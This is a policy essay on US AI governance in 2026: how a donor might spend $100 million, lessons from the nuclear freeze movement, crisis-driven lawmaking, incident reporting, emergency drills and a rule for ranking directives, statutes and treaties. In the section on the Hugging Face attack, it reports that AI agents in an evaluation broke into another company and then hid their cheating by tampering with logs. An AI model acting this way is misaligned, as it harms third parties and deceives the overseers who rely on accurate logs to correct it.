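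In the week of 30 November the group began a campaign costing at least $1 million for a halt to all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. The campaign could support Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, which he plans to reintroduce in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). No government has adopted a halt so far.

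The model is the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) also draws lessons for AI from it. Activists published a call for a freeze in 1980. In 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York, and voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a vote. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate did not, and the United States and the Soviet Union never froze their arsenals. In December 1987 the two countries agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles, though historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to that.

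Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, criticises the use of that movement as a model, citing the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called a freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Krauthammer's view is debatable, but timing is a problem either way. Even the House resolution took three years, although no rival industry was spending heavily against it.

Frightening news may also recruit people faster than money does. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, weekly volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, an older protest group, doubled to about 100. They reached 681 in the week that an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction (Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*). Donors can pay for staff to answer new volunteers' messages after such events.

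### Dividing $100 million over 18 months

Suppose an American citizen has $100 million in cash, starts on 1 January 2027 and wants results by the end of June 2028. One reasonable division, in millions of dollars, would be:

| Use | First 90 days | Next 15 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and briefings for officials | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Drafting bills and legal analysis | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Expert staff for Congress and agencies | 1 | 9 | 10 |
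| Verification research and trials | 3 | 22 | 25 |
| Public campaign | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Litigation | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Reserve | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| **Total** | **13** | **87** | **100** |

The donor could give away the whole sum in an afternoon, but most of it would sit unspent in the recipients' bank accounts. Lobbying can't absorb much more than $2 million in the first 90 days. Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, its record for a quarter, and a newcomer who offered more would be bidding for lobbyists who already have AI companies as clients.

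Donors can spend money fastest on advertising. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, began an $8 million campaign in five states in March 2026, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Existing groups can also use quick grants to extend contracts and hire people they have already interviewed. Donors can rent chips for verification trials immediately. Renting 1,000 H100s for a month would cost about $1.8 million, assuming a price of $2.50 an hour each.

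Staffing is the main constraint on most of the rest. A new institute needs a director before it can hire anyone else, and experts who move into government may wait months for security clearances. It is generally a crime for a donor to top up a federal executive-branch salary, but agencies can borrow staff from universities and some non-profits, and Congress accepts fellows from outside programmes. Secure chips would take years to develop, so money for them would buy only early designs before June 2028.

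Bill drafting gets only $8 million because good drafters are few. Dickens, who reviewed AI safety work for the research group Rethink Priorities before the 2026 elections, recommended drafting laws and talking to policymakers as two of the best neglected projects. Dickens cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that governance researchers outnumber advocates three to one. In its summary of the review, Rethink Priorities estimates that putting safety ideas into practice gets less than 10% as much funding as research. Both figures are rough, and Public First's $63 million has since made advocacy much less neglected, but most of that money went to elections rather than bill drafting.

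The reserve is for an accident or a scandal. Congressional leaders agreed on the chip bills five weeks after the Nvidia scandal broke, and a donor who had already spent everything could not have helped the sponsors in that time. Some of the reserve could also be used to defend legislators whom the industry attacks in the spring 2028 primaries. The donor spends nothing on the November 2028 election, because its winners take office six months after the donor's horizon ends.

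If the money were already in a private foundation, the donor could not spend it on lobbying but could still pay for verification, expert staff, litigation and most of the drafting, which together come to at most $48 million. These four uses are also the most likely to keep their value if AGI comes a decade later, when an advertisement from 2027 will be worth little. A donor who thinks catastrophe is possible but unlikely by mid-2028 should probably give more to these uses and less to the campaign.

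### The case against donors doing this

Donors are unelected, yet Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that senior officials, whose time is limited, make more time for them. A billionaire with a mistaken forecast could help pass a bad law, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Defenders of such giving reply that AI companies already use the same methods, and that a donor who favours caution is on the public's side. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

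That reply is only partly convincing, since a majority can worry about AI without supporting a particular donor's bill. Donors can make their influence easier to accept by giving under their own names, publishing the drafts they pay for and letting critics use the research. Irreplaceable has done badly by this standard, because its privacy page names two funds but no donors. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable pays organisers $2,000 a week and quotes a sceptic who called it astroturfing, or fake grassroots activism. Paid organisers are normal in politics and the nurses' union is a genuine organisation, but hidden donors still give opponents an easy way to discredit everyone else who took part.

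Advocacy can also backfire. Leading the Future lost two of its biggest backers over its attack on Bores, and a clumsy safety campaign could do similar damage to its own side. Dickens accepts this risk because no policy passes unless someone argues for it. From research on protests, Dickens concludes that peaceful ones tend to increase public support, while violent ones may reduce it. Dickens has no direct evidence about quieter work with officials, and thinks some past warnings made AI sound so important that people rushed to build it.

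Donors with AI shares have a conflict of interest. If a new rule raises the share price by 5%, someone who owns $2 billion of shares gains $100 million, which is the cost of the whole programme. This matters in practice because much of the money for AI safety comes from people in the industry. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, in the largest stock market debut in history, according to Denar's *Anthropic и OpenАi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот развој*. Two weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train successors.

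Such a delay would hold back Anthropic's own research, so the proposal isn't obviously self-serving, though it might still suit an established company better than a newcomer trying to catch up. Donors can best avoid a conflict of interest by selling their shares before they pay for advocacy, but early shareholders often have to wait about six months after a listing to sell, which is a third of this donor's time. Until then, they can disclose what they own and let people without AI shares choose which policies to support. A blind trust is a poor substitute for selling, because the donor knows which shares went into it.

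The industry can also outspend almost anyone. The biggest technology and AI companies spent $109 million on lobbying in 2025. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million during the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. But of the two AI super PAC networks, Public First, which favors regulation, spent more than its rival. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI complains that all the money is on the side of no regulation, which isn't true of these networks.

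Baumgartner and colleagues found that the richer side often fails to get what it wants, which is somewhat encouraging. But opponents of a new law can stop it with only 41 senators or one president. A donor's best chance of passing one is to divide the industry, as the GAIN AI Act did when Microsoft and Amazon backed it and Nvidia opposed it. Mandatory outside audits could also divide the industry, because some large developers already support them and would like their competitors to face the same cost.

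## Preparing in advance and choosing what to do first

A bill can wait in Congress for years and then pass within weeks of an accident or a scandal. Officials and donors can't choose when that will happen, but they can do much of the work beforehand. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments may agree on binding global rules for AI only after a crisis.

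A study of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic concluded that lasting reform depends on four conditions. Leaders must present the crisis as a shared threat, and people must accept somebody's authority to respond. An agency, law or international forum must already exist to carry out the decisions. Finally, enough powerful people must benefit from the reform to stop opponents from reversing it.

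The response to the Chernobyl disaster fits this account. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months later. They negotiated it at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before. By comparison, Congress took 22 months after Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, its main reform of American banking.

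The WannaCry ransomware attack shows how preparation can fail. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier, but many organisations, including Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it. The ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Some hospital trusts shut down their systems because they had not received central advice early enough.

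### After the attack on Hugging Face

The summer of 2026 is a test of whether an AI crisis leads to new rules. In July OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents then spent days hiding how they had cheated on the evaluation, partly by interfering with logs, according to testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

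Politicians reacted quickly. By 23 July, House members had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In early September, a Democrat and a Republican introduced another bill, on security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senators from both parties also demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

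On 29 September an advocacy group sued OpenAI in California, asking for an injunction to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing the next day, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. In November House members from both parties formed an AI caucus of more than two dozen. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to investigate the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond.

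But Congress did not pass a law. In early December the Associated Press still found no clear consensus on which ideas a final bill should include. The White House accord and the incident channel with China both came in September, though it is hard to know how much the attack contributed to either. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill, but unnamed sources said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation (LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

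The Nvidia scandal led to an agreement on chip bills within five weeks, but those bills were already well advanced in Congress and matched the president's stated policy. The bills on rogue agents were mostly new, and President Trump opposed restricting the industry. Senators also disagreed about China. Joni Ernst predicted that China would not pause if the United States did, while Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which is so strict about the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely.

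This comparison supports Wilkinson and colleagues' main claim, that a crisis is most useful when the means of responding already exist. But it covers only two cases, and the spy scandal, which unfolded just before and after an election, had other advantages. Five months may also be too soon to judge. If Congress took as long as it did to pass Dodd-Frank, it would pass a law in May 2028. At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research said that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, so a law passed then might barely come in time.

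The attack also gave Beijing little reason to change its policy, because one American company's agents had attacked another American company. Wilkinson and colleagues think global rules are most likely after a crisis that hurts all the major powers about equally. Such a crisis is not something to hope for, and an AI system that caused one might leave people unable to write rules afterwards.

### What to have ready

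Chatham House, the London institute that published Wilkinson and colleagues' work, recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties. Governments would settle the main duties and wording in advance, in separate parts that they could combine to suit the crisis. One model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits refrigerants that warm the climate. The United States had led the drafting of such an amendment years earlier. The draft did not persuade other governments to act, but it saved time once they were willing.

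For AI, a two-page text might be more useful than a full treaty. Officials could draft answers now to open questions about the incident channel with China, such as what counts as a serious loss of control. At home, Commerce lawyers could draft an is-informed letter with blanks for the company and the danger, and work out which legal grounds would hold up in court. Congressional staff could turn the FRONTIER Act's emergency power into a separate bill.

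Governments can also agree in advance on what would trigger action. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, responded in August with an if-then version of this idea. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research become too dangerous, and at what level. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research or to useful products. IFP does not claim that any company has reached such a threshold.

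The threshold is hard to set. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so if the threshold had been 2, officials and the company could have argued for months about whether the company had crossed it. A graded trigger would leave less to argue about. For example, a company might have to report monthly once the best estimate reached 1.5, and let in outside examiners once it reached 2. The rule would also have to name who makes the estimate.

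Officials can't respond to incidents they never hear about. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues point out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have made OpenAI disclose the July incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June, would cover models that a company uses only internally. It would require a report if such a model showed, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research.

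An agency can set up voluntary reporting without waiting for Congress. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends a hotline whose staff know how to recognise an AI emergency and regular interviews with employees of frontier companies. In one of the paper's scenarios, employees are worried about a dangerous system but don't know whom in government to tell. Publishing a telephone number would solve that problem cheaply, though employees would also need legal protection from their employers.

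Wasil and colleagues also want regular drills. An official might call a developer's duty officer at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and say that the company's agents have broken into a water utility. Observers would time how long it took to reach someone with the authority to stop the agents, and check whether that person could find every copy. Because OpenAI's agents interfered with logs, some of the drill's logs should be false.

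Trained staff take the longest to put in place. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. The government could complete their security checks in advance. The best candidates would often work for the companies they might have to investigate, so the reserve would also need academics and people from independent testing groups. For permanent staff, Fist and colleagues want CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, to have at least $84 million a year.

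### A rule for ranking measures

Nobody has time to prepare everything, so an official or donor needs some way to choose. One simple rule is:

value = chance of adoption × chance that the measure acts before the deadline × effect

A measure's deadline is the date after which it would be too late to prevent the harm, and its effect is how much good it would do if it were in place by then. All the numbers below are invented. In the "later deadlines" case, the deadline is 12, 24 or 48 months away with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. In the "earlier deadlines" case, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

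| Measure | Chance of adoption | Effect | Lead time | Value with later deadlines | Value with earlier deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 0.3 | 1 | 1 month | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Statute | 0.15 | 4 | 20 months | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Treaty | 0.05 | 20 | 36 months | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The statute takes effect in time if the deadline is 24 or 48 months away. In the later-deadline case, the chance of that is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the statute's value is 0.15 × 0.7 × 4 = 0.42. The treaty takes effect in time only if the deadline is 48 months away, so its value is 0.05 × 0.4 × 20 = 0.40. The directive always takes effect in time, so its value is the same in both cases.

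The inputs are too rough for the gap between 0.42 and 0.40 to matter. If the treaty's chance of adoption were 0.06 instead of 0.05, its value would be 0.48 and it would rank first. It is more useful to work out which beliefs about the deadline would change the order. With these adoption chances and effects, the statute beats the directive if the chance that the deadline is over 20 months away is more than 50%, and the treaty beats the directive if the chance that it is over 36 months away is more than 30%.

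People should also count only the difference they can make. An official who drafts directives might raise the chance of one from 0.3 to 0.6, which adds 0.30 under either set of deadlines. A donor could hardly affect that decision but might raise the statute's chance from 0.15 to 0.20, which adds 0.14 with later deadlines and 0.06 with earlier ones. So the two could agree on every number in the table and still be right to work on different measures.

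### What the rule leaves out

The rule scores each measure alone, but measures affect one another. For example, a statute requiring companies to report their training runs would give inspectors information that a treaty needs. Suppose passing the statute would double the treaty's chance of adoption to 0.10. With later deadlines, this would raise the treaty's value by 0.40. The statute has a 0.15 chance of passing, so this effect adds 0.06 to the statute's own value, bringing it to 0.48.

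One measure can also block or weaken another. If a court struck down a hasty directive, the next official might be afraid to issue a better one. A permanent ban on chip sales would leave a president with less to offer China in return for inspections, and a weak federal law could override stronger state laws.

The rule also assumes that a measure can do no harm. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that Congress writes the statute so badly that its effect is −4 instead of 4. The average effect falls to 2, and the statute's value with later deadlines falls to 0.21, below the directive's. That is a good reason to pay for careful drafting before paying for a campaign. Some of the harm would also last as long as the law stayed in force, even if the feared AI system never arrived.

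Both sets of probabilities put the deadline within four years. Someone who gives substantial weight to a deadline in 2040 or 2050 should add a later date to the calculation. That would favor measures that take longer, such as secure chips, and make the lasting costs of a bad law count for more.

### Two schedules

Suppose a senior official at the Commerce Department and an American donor both start in January 2027. Neither knows when the deadline will come, so each tries to finish something useful by the 6-, 18- and 48-month marks.

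| Date | What the official should have done | Why by then |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 (6 months) | Drafted directives and criteria for lifting them; opened a confidential incident line; run two drills | None of this needs a new law |
| June 2028 (18 months) | Helped Congress write a reporting duty and an emergency power; hired the first examiners; tested verification with an ally | The next defence bill should pass in December 2027 |
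| December 2030 (48 months) | Begun provisional licensing, if Congress has allowed it; helped negotiate a limit that inspectors can check; recommended which powers should expire | A new president takes office in January 2029 |

The official can draft criteria without the Commerce Secretary's approval but would need it to publish them. Even if the Secretary refuses, the draft is worth having, because an accident might quickly change the Secretary's mind. The last row depends on the next president. If that president opened treaty talks in February 2029 and they went as fast as New START's, the treaty would enter into force in November 2030, with a month to spare.

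| Date | What the donor should have done | Why by then |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 (6 months) | Hired bill drafters; extended grants to existing groups; opened the first verification prizes | People already in the field can start at once |
| June 2028 (18 months) | Paid for a full trial of verification; trained a reserve of outside examiners; used the reserve fund if a crisis came | Officials could use the results in the next round of talks |
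| December 2030 (48 months) | Helped establish a lasting testing institute; supported secure chip designs through outside attacks | Secure chips take years to develop |

Prizes suit a donor because federal law already lets agencies run contests with private money. Fist and colleagues describe a contest in which teams run small computing clusters and sign mock agreements about how to use them. A team could win money by cheating without getting caught, or by proving that another team had cheated. Even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification, so a contest could noticeably enlarge the field.

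Hardware would be the main expense. Fist and colleagues estimate that an ideal cluster for prototypes would cost tens of millions of dollars, which could use up all of the $25 million set aside for verification in the $100 million programme. The donor should ask chipmakers and cloud companies to lend equipment, and could start with contests that need only data, such as identifying a training run from its power use.

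Both schedules should change as new evidence arrives. If better evidence in mid-2027 pointed to a deadline within a year, the official should stop work on licensing and concentrate on directives and drills, and the donor should spend the reserve sooner. If progress slowed, both could move effort from the first row to the last.

### If the timelines are wrong

Someone who warns of a disaster by a certain date may lose credibility if the date passes without one. Wasil and colleagues recall that in 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate committee that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. Fist and colleagues describe a continuing debate in 2026 about whether AI meaningfully helps novices make biological weapons. Amodei's warning was about what AI could make possible, so the debate doesn't refute it, but opponents can still quote the dates.

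People who warn about short timelines can limit the damage to their credibility from failed predictions by giving probabilities and saying what evidence would change them. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe within two years, but announces that it is coming, will probably look foolish when the two years are up. Stating the 10% would make them harder to discredit but also easier to ignore, so advocates will be tempted to leave it out.

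A poor law can last much longer than a bad reputation. Winter and Bullock give the example of California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and it had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model it was built on. That figure excludes earlier experiments. The bill would still have covered the biggest American developers, but it would have missed a kind of model that its drafters surely wanted to include.

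Legislators would have needed a new bill to correct the definition. Passing one is even harder in Washington, where Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Winter and Bullock therefore prefer to let an agency define which models a law covers and update the definition. That gives unelected officials more power, so Congress should limit that power.

Emergency powers also pass to later governments, which may use them for other purposes. Winter and Bullock left an expansion of the Defense Production Act out of their proposals for this reason, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. They favour testing, hiring and whistleblower protection because these help a government protect people without giving it much more power to threaten them. The weakness of this approach is that an agency could be well informed about a model but have no power to stop it. To address this, Chatham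 House proposes giving governments contingency powers that start only under defined conditions and remain subject to the courts.

Overestimating the time available could be worse than underestimating it. Congress can repair a bad law, however slowly, but people may not be able to recover from losing control of a superintelligence. This justifies acting on fairly small probabilities, but not adopting a measure that would probably fail to prevent the disaster.

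### Acting now or building the capacity to act

Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the government's ability to regulate later. They think the spending would be worthwhile even with a 95% chance of wasting the money. The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

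IFP's 23 recommendations follow a similar principle, that a measure should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research proves less dangerous than feared. But the list includes tighter chip controls and faster construction of American data centres. Someone who fears that an American developer will lose control of its own system would not consider it low-risk to give that developer more computing power.

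The ranking example can show when preparation helps. Suppose a crisis in month 6 doubles the statute's chance of adoption to 0.3. If nobody has prepared, the law still takes 20 months and starts to work in month 26, in time only for the 48-month deadline. If drafters and trained staff are ready, it takes 11 months and starts to work in month 17, in time for the 24-month deadline as well. Preparation raises the statute's value from 0.48 to 0.84 with later deadlines and from 0.12 to 0.36 with earlier ones.

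Preparation therefore triples the statute's value for the person with the shorter timelines, but only if the crisis comes early enough. If it came in month 14, the prepared law would start to work in month 25, just too late for the 24-month deadline, and preparation would add nothing in this example.

Building capacity also takes time. Winter and Bullock say that it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, so their plan suits someone who expects to have those years. They also accept that substantive regulation might become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were visible. They published the essay in April 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and METR's findings at Anthropic. A reader who finds those events convincing could accept their whole argument and still conclude that it is time to regulate.

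A reader who expects the deadline by 2030 should press for a short law in 2027 that requires reports on internal use, grants an emergency power and sets an expiry date, rather than wait for a fully staffed regulator. Someone who expects the deadline after 2030 can reasonably build the regulator first and decide later how much power it needs. Both would benefit from the reports, because examiners need real cases to learn from.
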